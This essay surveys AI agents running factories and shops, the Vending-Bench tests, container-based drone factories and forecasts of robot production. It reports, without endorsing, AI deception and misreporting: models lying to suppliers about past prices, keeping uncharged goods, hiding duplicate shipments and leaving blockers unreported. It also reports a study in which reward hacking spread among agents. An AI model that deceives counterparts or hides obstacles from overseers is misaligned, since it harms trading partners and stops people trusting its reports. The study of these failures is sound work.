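Midea uses agents more widely than the other manufacturers described here. In August 2025 the certification body WRCA named its washing-machine plant in Jingzhou, central China, the world's first "agentic factory". *全工序AI智能体进厂* ("AI agents enter the factory at every step"), an article in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (Wang, 2026), reports that a "factory brain" at the plant works with 14 agents on 38 kinds of task, including planning materials, maintaining equipment, managing energy and checking on orders.

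| Midea plant | Result the company reports |
|---|---|
| Jingzhou, China | Scheduling response improved by 90%; overall efficiency up 80% |
| Guangzhou, China | Production time lost to logistics jams down from about 700 hours a month to between 100 and 180 |
| Thailand | Time from order to delivery down 43%; defect rate halved |

A 90% improvement in scheduling response doesn't show that the schedules are better, because a program can produce a bad schedule quickly. The Thai plant also introduced new training and quality procedures, so the agents may have caused only part of its gains. Midea has not published how often people override the agents, or compared its plants with similar ones without them.

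The Guangzhou plant is the clearest example of how people and agents divide the work. Its general manager told Wang that an agentic factory "brings its own brain", whereas earlier digital factories needed people to direct them. Staff used to spend half an hour on checks before switching a production line to another product. Now five or six agents arrange the change among themselves, but an employee still gives final approval, which takes five minutes. That may be enough time for a real check, or the approval may be a formality if the agents are almost always right.

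Other factories use agents mainly for smaller decisions. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) describes an air-conditioner complex in Guangzhou where the electronics company TCL runs more than 2,000 AI agents on data from 32,000 sensors. The agents are especially useful for inspection, where infrared sensors find refrigerant leaks. One unit leaves the line every seven seconds, so much of this work has to fall in the table's first row. Xinhua also reports that TCL's rival Gree cut the workforce on one assembly line from over 70 people to 20, but that mostly reflects how many workers the line needs rather than who manages it.

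### AI agents that run shops

Experiments with shops give better evidence about AI managers because the organisers have described the failures in detail. A shop has no production line, but its manager has to buy stock, set prices, deal with suppliers and sometimes direct staff.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase of the experiment, *Project Vend*, the agent, called Claudius, ran the shop for about a month and lost money. Its mistakes included letting employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

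The team used newer models in the second phase and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what Claudius had paid for each item. They also added an agent to design merchandise and a "chief executive" agent to supervise Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared and that the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

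Requiring Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. It had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices went up and waits became longer, but the promises became more realistic. A factory could impose a similar rule, such as requiring an agent to check stock before it promises a delivery date.

The supervising agent helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many weaknesses. A factory may therefore get little protection from using one copy of a model to check another.

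People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and helped the agents when they ran into problems. Claudius and its supervisor were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic's staff were deliberately looking for weaknesses, so ordinary customers would probably cause fewer failures. But a factory's suppliers can also make money by misleading its buyer.

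### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, moves stock, sets prices and pays $2 a day to keep the machine in place. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the test measures whether a model can keep track of a business over a long period.

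| Model | Average final balance (rounded) | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 | 18 |

These results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, so a newer model is not always a better manager.

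According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times what GPT-6 Astra earned. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate it would reach $63,000 in almost five years, although progress could speed up, and the human figure doesn't come from people taking the test. Cost is less of an obstacle, since a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in computing fees.

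Some of the models also made money dishonestly. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did so without lying, so a high score did not require deception. A factory's suppliers might be less willing to help with a late delivery if they discovered such lies.

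### Managing real staff

Andon Labs also runs a real shop with an AI manager. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Andon Labs' founders leased premises in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna's task was to run a profitable business and manage its human staff.

The shop had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Four months' rent comes to $30,000, so the lease the founders chose probably explains much of the loss. Luna's treatment of its staff is better evidence of how well it manages. It approved every request for time off, including some made at short notice that left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna told them not to worry. It also posted one employee's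 salary in a public channel.

Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the AI manager, Luna, dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy. Luna had written the policy itself and then forgotten it. One worker told The New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

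Hiring seems easier to automate. When Andon Labs opened a café, its lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without help, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs says its approach has no human decision-makers, but the company legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. It also monitors Luna, its AI manager, so the experiment doesn't show how an AI manager would perform without monitoring.

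### What recent tests imply for a plant

Several tests from November 2026 measured abilities that a factory manager would need, though none of them took place in a factory.

The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, but most of the tasks involve software. Rescheduling a week's production might take a planner less than 27 hours, and a model that often fails could still be useful for it because a digital twin can test each plan. If half of all attempts succeed and failures are independent, four attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one good plan. Nobody can test a choice of supplier so quickly, so a 50% success rate would be much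 more damaging there.

Results on ordinary office work are less encouraging. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Consistency matters because a factory makes many similar decisions every day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question. A plant that made 500 such decisions a day at 97% accuracy would get about 15 wrong. The error rate may be lower for everyday decisions, because the exam used only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. Visual perception caused 73%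 of the errors, which is a reason to keep using specialised inspection equipment.

A manager also needs to learn about problems quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If a scheduling agent didn't report a missing delivery, the plant might not discover the shortage until the tray was empty. Added instructions substantially reduced the omissions in OpenAI's coding agent. A plant could also connect its stock counts directly to an alarm, so it wouldn't have to rely on the agent's report.

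Plants with many agents also face the risk that cheating will spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheating did little to prevent the spread. If one inspection agent started passing products without checking them, others that could see its results might do the same. Keeping inspection agents from seeing one another's work might help, but it would also make it harder for them to share information about defects.

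### Will AI direct people before robots replace them?

Many plans for self-copying factories would automate control last. For example, the lunar schemes of Freitas and Zachary and of Metzger and colleagues allowed for people on Earth to direct the machines that did the physical work.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers first and robots to replace those workers later. They argue that cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones because they avoid the difficulties of the physical world, cover a narrower range in important fields and leave far more data to learn from. Companies keep many records of office work, while data on physical work is expensive to collect.

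So far, machines have taken over repetitive work first, whether physical or clerical. Automation has therefore not moved strictly from manual work to management, or the reverse. FANUC automated machining at night decades before any AI agent hired a barista, but scheduling software is also old. Fitting a robot's hand and dealing with an unreliable supplier are both still difficult to automate.

Davidson and Hadshar's order seems more likely for this remaining work. An AI agent can already recruit staff and buy stock, although it makes mistakes. Copying the agent costs little and requires no new machinery, whereas each additional robot needs motors, reducers and maintenance.

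Putting AI in charge of people before robots would also hide some of its weaknesses. Luna's staff reminded it of things it had forgotten, and Anthropic's employees stopped the onion contract. Factory workers would probably also step in when an instruction made no sense. Managers might then conclude that the AI was reliable enough to direct robots, which may carry out the same instruction without questioning it.

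### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise total physical output about tenfold before robots replace human workers. They describe their work as a rough research note. The estimate multiplies three gains:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

For the first factor, Davidson and Hadshar cite studies which find that a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. They suggest that AI could monitor people through cameras and microphones and advise each of them. Doubling output would require everyone to match the top of that range. Advice can correct a poor method, but it helps less with strength, dexterity or fatigue. They reply that AI might also help people do better than today's best workers.

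Even a much faster worker may have to wait for a machine. If half the time in a job is machine time, doubling the worker's speed raises output by only a third:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2) = 1.33

The second factor is based on evidence that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Better planning probably explains some of this gap, but top firms may also have newer machines, better locations or products that sell for more. Some may also employ better workers, an advantage already included in the first factor. If management accounts for half of the extra output, the second factor drops from 3 to 2.

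The third factor comes from assuming that AI takes over office jobs and enough people move into manual work to double the manual workforce. This adds labour without making anyone more productive. The new workers would need training and machines. In a standard economic model where labour and equipment contribute equally, doubling the workers with the same equipment multiplies output by the square root of 2, or about 1.4. The multiplier could be closer to 2 in factories that run one shift, because the new workers could use the machines at night.

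| Factor | Davidson and Hadshar | More cautious example |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.33 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.4 |
| Total | 12, rounded to 10 | 3.7 |

The cautious figures are only illustrations, but modest changes in each factor greatly change the total. Even a fourfold increase would be very large, and it would require roughly four times the materials and parts, minus any savings on waste. Smelters and chip plants that already run around the clock would gain little from faster workers or an extra shift, so factories that depend on them might not reach the full increase until new smelters and chip plants are built.

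## Can robots and weapons be made close to the front?

Drone assembly lines are much easier to add than smelters or chip plants. A small drone has few parts, most of which arrive finished, and several companies now sell a container with the equipment to print the rest and assemble the drone. The containers are sold for forward production, which means making or assembling equipment close to the fighting instead of shipping it from home. So far, these companies offer to make drones and spare parts near a front, but not industrial robots or humanoids.

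### Why armies want forward production

The US Navy worries about "contested logistics", in which an enemy can attack the ships, aircraft and trucks that carry supplies. *A Drone Factory at Sea* (Magill, 2026) quotes Dan Magy, chief executive of the American drone maker Firestorm Labs, who gave the Strait of Hormuz as a current example. In the Pacific, supplies must also travel long distances. In May 2026 a US military programme gave Firestorm $30 million to supply an undisclosed customer there with five portable factories and more than 200 of its Tempest drones, along with training, according to *US Advances Distributed Indo-Pacific Drone Warfare with Firestorm xCell Microfactories* (Army Recognition, 2026).

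Drones also go out of date quickly. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones at Ukraine in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. These drones fly at up to 600 kilometres an hour, and the Reuters report *Russia builds major new drone attack base in six weeks* (2026) says this is too fast for the interceptor drones that Ukraine designed against slower, piston-engined models. Any stockpile of those interceptors became much less useful within weeks. The Finnish company Sensofusion (2026) argues that armies should therefore build up the capacity to make drones instead of stockpiling them.

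A portable factory would have helped only partly in this case. Sensofusion says its interceptors have flown faster than 350 kilometres an hour. To catch a jet flying at 600, an interceptor would probably need more powerful motors and batteries as well as a new frame, and the factory can print only the frame.

A large factory is an obvious target, so Ukraine has spread production out, mostly without moving it to the front.

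### Ukraine's dispersed production

Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026) counts more than 500 companies that make drones in Ukraine, 40 to 50 of them market leaders. The state places orders and the companies compete for them. Many drone makers began in improvised home workshops that volunteers paid for. OSW's *Game of drones*, a study from a Warsaw research institute, notes that starting this way made production harder to bomb and let workshops build what a particular unit wanted. It also left Ukraine's drone forces with more than 250 models of uneven quality.

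The table gives recent output figures from Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026), UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) and Defense News. The pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone steers by live video from its camera.

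| Type | Output | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All drones | 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million | President Zelensky, July 2026 |
| FPV drones | 8 to 9 million expected in 2026 | Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, November 2026 |
| Interceptors | About 1,000 a day | President Zelensky, early 2026 |
| Long-range drones | About 300 a day, with a plan for 1,000 | Militarnyi, August 2026 |

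OSW put total output at about 2.2 million in 2024, so production has risen more than fourfold in about two years. At least for interceptors, money limits production more than factory space does. Zelensky said that Ukraine could make twice as many if it had the budget.

Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that drone deliveries to the ministry were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. This is an increase of about 270%, not the widely repeated 370%, and it is in deliveries to the ministry rather than national production.

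People still do the assembly. *A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026) describes a line at the Ukrainian company Vyrii Industries where nine people each do one step, such as mounting the motors or fixing the wiring. The line finishes a drone every three minutes, so each drone takes 27 minutes of labour. Before, one person built four to six drones a day, or one every 80 to 120 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Vyrii made its workers three to four times as productive by dividing the job, without replacing any of them with robots.

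Most of this production happens in workshops spread around the country, not near the front. The work nearest the front is modification. Engineers work beside combat units, and some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before using them.

### Portable factories

Companies in at least five other countries have put drone production into containers or trailers. In the table, an asterisk marks the maker's own figure, and a dash means the press reports give no figure.

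| Factory | Form | Crew | Output | Price | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensofusion, Finland | One 20-foot container | 3* | About 50 interceptors a day* | From $2.4 million* | None announced at launch |
| Firestorm xCell, US | Two 20-foot containers | – | About 50 larger drones a month* | – | Military exercises, Arctic cold, 12 days at sea |
| Per Se Systems, France | Trailer | – | Up to 10 drones an hour* | – | With 12 French Army regiments |
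| 3DFENSE, Czech Republic | Eight production containers, one for storage, one for control | – | Up to 1,600 small drones a month* | – | Mock-up at a trade fair |
| Skydagger MDF500, Turkey | One 40-foot container | – | Over 500 FPV drones a month* | – | None announced at launch |

Sensofusion's container holds industrial 3D printers, an assembly station and a stock of parts. The company planned to start deliveries in May 2026. Its founder told the Washington Examiner that anyone who can put together IKEA furniture can assemble the drones (*Finnish firm launching three-man drone factories for rapid, remote production*, 2026).

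Firestorm's xCell may be closer in speed to Sensofusion's container than Defense News suggests. Defense News describes the xCell as much slower, but the two figures count different things. DroneXL (2025) reports Firestorm's claim that an xCell can make 50 Group 2 airframes a month (21 to 55 pounds in the US military's weight groups), hundreds of lighter Group 1 airframes, or thousands of frames for quadcopters, the small drones with four rotors. These figures count frames, which are only part of a drone.

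Firestorm has the best testing record. In the summer of 2026, its team ran an xCell aboard the warship USS Essex on the way to an exercise in Hawaii. Ceder (2026), in *Firestorm Labs builds drones aboard USS Essex without shore resupply*, reports that the xCell made more than 1,000 parts and that service members assembled 12 Squall quadcopters in waves up to 12 feet high. The drones later flew as mock attackers. That is one drone a day over the 12 days at sea, though drones were not the main purpose of the trial. The printers could not have made the 48 motors that 12 quadcopters need, so someone must have brought them aboard.

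Per Se's trailer can run for 19 hours on its generator. Defense News calls this "autonomous operation", but the phrase appears to mean that the trailer needs no outside power, not that it runs without a crew. At ten drones an hour, the trailer could make 190 before refuelling if it had the parts.

Each 3DFENSE production container can make 200 of the smallest drone model a month, 120 of the next size up or 80 of the largest, according to Militarnyi's *Mobile Factory for UAV Production Was Developed in Czech Republic*. A full set of eight would therefore make 640 of the largest a month. Skydagger announced its own container in November 2026. That container has solar panels, climate control, a fire-resistant battery store and a semi-automatic assembly line, according to CNews' *Разработчики Bayraktar создали мобильную фабрику FPV-дронов* (2026) ("Bayraktar's developers have created a mobile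 FPV-drone factory").

The American company Machina comes closest to having robots make weapons near a front. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports that Machina has a $9 million contract to prove that its robots can build LUCAS drones, American copies of Iran's Shahed attack drone, at remote locations. Each production cell travels in two containers and has two robot arms that shape the airframe from metal, according to UA.News' *Machina receives $9 million for containerized production of LUCAS airframes*.

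One cell takes two to five days per airframe, so it would make 6 to 15 a month. Machina's chief executive estimates that a 12-foot airframe will cost $15,000 to $40,000. The contract runs for 18 months. The first two sites are in the United States, and a later one may be in Kuwait. Machina has flown a half-size model, which was unstable in crosswinds until the company moved the engine. The robots make only the airframe, so the engine, electronics and warhead must come from elsewhere.

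### What 1,000 interceptors a day would take

If Sensofusion's figures are right, its containers could match Ukraine's output of interceptors surprisingly cheaply:

- 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 containers
- 20 × $2.4 million = $48 million
- 20 × 3 = 60 people per shift

The number of shifts is uncertain, but three seems more realistic than one. If three people make 50 drones in one eight-hour shift, each drone takes 29 minutes of labour. That is almost as fast as Vyrii's nine-person line, even though the container's crew has basic training and also has to look after the printers. If the container needs three shifts to make 50, each drone takes 86 minutes and the 20 containers need 180 people.

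Parts would soon cost more than the containers. Sensofusion says each interceptor costs less than $580. At $580 each, 1,000 a day would cost $580,000 and pass the containers' $48 million cost in 83 days. The true figure may be higher, because Ukraine's Sting interceptor costs about $2,500. At that price, the drones would cost more than the containers after 20 days.

Each container comes with enough materials for 2,000 drones, which would last 40 days at full production speed. After that, someone would have to deliver parts for 1,000 drones every day, including 4,000 motors if each drone has four.

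### From a lost drone to its replacement

The chain below combines Ukrainian practice with what the makers of portable factories describe.

1. **Loss report: a person.** A pilot loses a drone, and the unit counts what it has left. Since June 2025 Ukrainian brigades in key sectors have ordered FPV drones directly from selected makers through a state website, DOT-Chain Defence.
2. **Design choice: people.** Pilots and engineers decide whether to replace the drone with the same model or change it. Sensofusion says a crew can download a new design and begin making it within hours. Defense One imagines a soldier scanning a broken part and an AI system redesigning and printing it with little oversight.
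3. **Printing: mostly machines.** Printers build the frame layer by layer, day and night. People load the material and take out the parts.
4. **Assembly: people.** Sensofusion has a "manned assembly station" for motors and electronics. Firestorm and Skydagger call their lines semi-automated but don't list the steps that machines do.
5. **Testing: people.** Sensofusion's crew does the final checks. At Vyrii an inspector examines every drone and sends faulty ones back to the worker who assembled them.
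6. **Arming: people.** Explosives usually come through a separate supply chain. Zelensky said that several foreign buyers had complained after companies sold them interceptors with no warheads and without the expertise to use them.
7. **Dispatch: people.** Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony potápějí ruské lodě a NATO je chce* (2026) ("Ukrainian drones sink Russian ships and NATO wants them") reports that drones already in stock reach Ukrainian units nine days after the order, on average. The American defence research agency DARPA has asked industry for ideas for a container that would store, launch, recover and recharge drones by itself.
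8. **Reordering parts: software, with people delivering.** Sensofusion offers an AI program that buys materials once the first stock runs out.

Software like the four-layer design for 3D printing could probably connect the order, the design file and the printers with little human help. Assembly and arming will be harder to automate, because both involve handling small, varied or dangerous parts in a cramped space. Whether the finished drone may choose its own target depends on the rules on autonomous weapons and does not affect how the factory works.

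### Why this is resupply and not self-replication

Suppose one container makes 50 drones a day and the army loses 10% of its fleet each day. If D(t) is the number of drones on day t, then

D(t + 1) = 0.9 × D(t) + 50

| Day | Starting with no drones | Starting with 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 261 | 739 |
| 14 | 386 | 614 |
| 30 | 479 | 521 |
| 60 | 499 | 501 |

Both fleets settle at 500 drones, where the army loses 50 a day and the container replaces them. In general, a fleet settles at daily output divided by the daily loss rate, here 50 ÷ 0.1. Adding a second container or halving the loss rate would raise the limit to 1,000. If the container stopped producing drones, the fleet would shrink by half in about a week.

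The limit exists because drones do not build containers. A fleet of 400 gets the same 50 new drones a day as a fleet of 40. In a self-replicating population, a fleet ten times as large would add machines ten times as fast.

Most FPV drones and interceptors fly only once, so the relevant figure for them is the 50 a day that the army can use. OSW estimates that a Ukrainian brigade needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month. A container making FPV drones at Sensofusion's claimed rate would supply 1,500 a month, or 60% of one brigade's needs.

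For the fleet to grow exponentially, the number of containers would have to grow in proportion to the number already there. Suppose that each container, with the drones and other machines around it, could produce another container every 100 days. One container would become two after 100 days, four after 200 and eight after 300. The fleet would reach about 3,700 drones after 300 days, slightly fewer than 500 per container, because its growth lags behind the number of containers.

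This would require several changes:

- The system would have to make printers, assembly equipment, motors, batteries and chips as well as frames, or outside suppliers would have to keep doubling their deliveries.
- Each new container would need either three more people or robots that could do their work.
- Some machines would have to make containers instead of drones, which would reduce the number of drones available at first.
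- Each container would have to produce more than one successor, on average, before the enemy destroyed it. If containers survived for 50 days and took 100 to build a successor, their number would fall.

An army could get the same growth by buying twice as many containers every 100 days. But then people would decide on and pay for each doubling, and factories at home would build the additional containers.

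### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a container factory still needs parts delivered. Defense News points out that it can print airframes but not motors, batteries, speed controllers, radios or sensors, which have to arrive by the same routes the factory is supposed to make unnecessary. Many of these parts come from China, so a container factory near the front may also depend on a supplier thousands of kilometres away.

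Sensofusion's answer is the stock of parts that comes with the container, while 3DFENSE promises to supply every part itself. A stock would work well if a road closed for two weeks, but poorly in a year-long blockade. Firestorm's co-founder Chad McCoy told Army Recognition that in a blockade "the machine doesn't stop", but production would stop once the motors ran out. One advantage of containers is that a ship can probably carry parts for more drones than it could carry finished ones, because frames are bulky while motors and circuit boards pack tightly.

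Defense News also warned that vibration, dust, temperature swings and unsteady power could spoil printed parts, and that no company had shown sustained production outside a controlled environment. The later Essex trial answered some of these concerns. McCoy said in CBN News' *Weapons Factory to the Battlefield* that heavy seas did not affect the prints. His company has an interest in saying so, but the drones did fly. The trial lasted only 12 days, though, and a ship has little dust and a steady power supply, so it was an easier test than a dusty field with a failing generator would be.

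An enemy could also destroy or capture a container, along with its printers, electronics and design files. Defense News credits this point to CSIS, but the CSIS article it quotes is about materials in drone supply chains and does not discuss portable factories. Sensofusion suggests placing containers far apart, so that a strike destroys only one. This protects total output but not the design files, because a single captured container could hold them all. A crew could keep the designs on a distant server and download them when needed, but jamming might then stop production.

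Sensofusion's factory looks like any other shipping container, and the company suggests hiding it among hundreds of them. That would work only where there are many containers, such as in a port. Its power supply, deliveries and staff coming and going could still give it away, as could any drone test flights nearby. Machina's cell would be harder to hide because it weighs about 54 tonnes and measures 20 by 36 feet when installed.

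Ukrainian officials object instead that the factory is the easier part to buy. Artem Moroz of Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed programme for defence start-ups, said that the real advantage is the infrastructure behind the drones. One European country that had bought interceptors asked Zelensky for more operators, and he refused. A container factory that replaces lost drones every day may still be of little use to an army without enough trained pilots, radar or explosives.

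Soldiers' requests suggest that the strongest case for manufacturing near the front may be spare parts. The crew of the Essex asked Firestorm to print a rotor part for an Apache helicopter, an adapter for an inflatable life preserver and replacement valve handwheels. McCoy said that almost all of the 1,000 parts were new to the company. A ship may need only one of a part and wait weeks for it, and many such parts are a single piece of plastic. Printing the part on board removes the need to deliver it, whereas a drone with a printed frame still needs its other parts delivered.

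### Comparison with large plants at home

The claims made for portable factories compare very well with those made for ordinary plants. Army Recognition's *Germany Ramps Up TYTAN Counter-Drone Production to 3,000 Interceptors per Month* (2026) describes a new factory in Bavaria. According to Sensofusion, two of its containers would make as many interceptors for less than $5 million.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *PDW Unveils New 90,000 Sq Ft Manufacturing Facility* gives the capacity of PDW's American plant as 5,000 FPV drones and 350 larger ones a month. A 20-foot container has about 160 square feet of floor, so at 1,500 drones a month, Sensofusion's container would make nearly 160 times as many drones per square foot as PDW's plant. Much of the gap must arise because PDW's building also houses design and flight testing, while a container mainly prints frames and joins them to finished parts.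 But the gap is so large that Sensofusion's figure needs an independent test before an army relies on it.

Large plants have the advantage for parts that stay the same. *Scaling Drone Manufacturing Through the Gigafactory Model* (Lund and Obeng, 2025), a thesis by two American officers, examined the parts lists of several drones to see which parts a large central factory should make. It found that airframes, propellers and motor assemblies suit central production best because they are uniform. It recommends making standard parts centrally and using stocks or dispersed production for parts that are scarce worldwide, such as battery cells and magnets.

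Portable factories make the airframe, which a central plant could make more cheaply, and import the scarce parts. This makes sense only if shipping frames is slow or dangerous, or if the frame changes often. In Ukraine, where stocked drones arrive in nine days, a portable factory at the front could save about a week per order. On a Pacific island under blockade, it could save months, as long as the army had already stored enough motors and batteries there. Storing finished drones there would be simpler but would leave the army with old models if the enemy changed tactics. The five xCells that Firestorm is sending to the region come with more than 200 finished Tempest drones, about as many as the five could make in a month at the claimed rate.

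## How fast could a machine population grow?

A portable factory adds drones at a steady rate, but an industry that keeps adding factories can grow exponentially even if people do all the work. Human-run robot production is therefore the natural baseline for judging claims about self-replicating machines.

### Robot production run by people

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots companies made in 2025 and how quickly annual output had been doubling since 2022. Their component counts also suggested that gearboxes would run short first.

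| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable because it starts from very small numbers and most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing rather than work. If it continued, companies would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a projection Denain and Rivière consider very speculative. Quadrupeds are a better guide because customers already use them for inspection and security.

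To estimate the effect of a sudden surge in demand, they looked at how much faster annual output grew once a war created one.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
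| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the highest figure, for rubber, and the lowest, for FPV drones. The FPV figure looks low, since Ukraine's total drone output has more than doubled each year since 2024.

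Output of quadruped robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year, doubling every 10 months. Multiplying that growth by 1.4 to 2.2 would raise it to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold a year, and output would double every 5 to 7 months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

Extra orders produce few extra robots until new factories open. Building a factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 at best, while in most Western countries it takes more than two years. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. In the West, converting an old car plant can be quicker than building a new one. Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

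Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière think 40,000 to 120,000 people could run them, but that estimate may be far too low. Agility, an American humanoid maker, plans to employ 500 people in a plant of 70,000 square feet. At that ratio, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer people per square foot, but the reduction would have to be very large for their estimate to hold.

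Their projections for the end of 2030 assume that robots become far more useful at the end of 2027 and that demand then surges.

| Type | Clearly achievable (a year) | Plausible | Very ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime comparisons alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoids. The table's figures are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and would also need more gearboxes.

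These projections leave out robots building robots. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run everything, and they expect robot labour to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots.

### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, arrives at a much larger number by assuming that carmakers could switch to robots as they switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1,500 kilograms. If the same plants turned out half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make

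90 million × 1,500 × 0.5 ÷ 80 = about 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the switch could take less than five years. If car plants proved unsuitable, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years with output doubling annually. Todd guesses that advanced AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past expansions.

Weight is a poor measure of how hard a robot is to make. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 6 billion reducers, or 2,000 times current output. To reach that in five years, reducer makers would have to double their output every five and a half months. One reader of Todd's article objected that the flow of materials usually limits production more than the factory does, and that cars can be built with much looser fits than a machine full of precise joints. The reader expected the expansion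 to take 20 years. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* estimated that going from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years.

Todd's calculation shows that the world already shapes enough metal for a billion robots a year, but it is little help in estimating how soon anyone could make the robots' precision parts.

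### When robots begin to add robots

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) combines steady production by people with growth that comes from the existing robots. In a simplified version of the model, if there are N robots,

robots added per year = q + r × N

Suppose people build 1 million robots a year (q), and every 100 existing robots contribute enough work to build another 10 each year (r = 0.1). The robots' contribution matches the people's once there are 10 million robots. Starting from none, this takes

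ln 2 ÷ r = 0.693 ÷ 0.1 = 6.9 years

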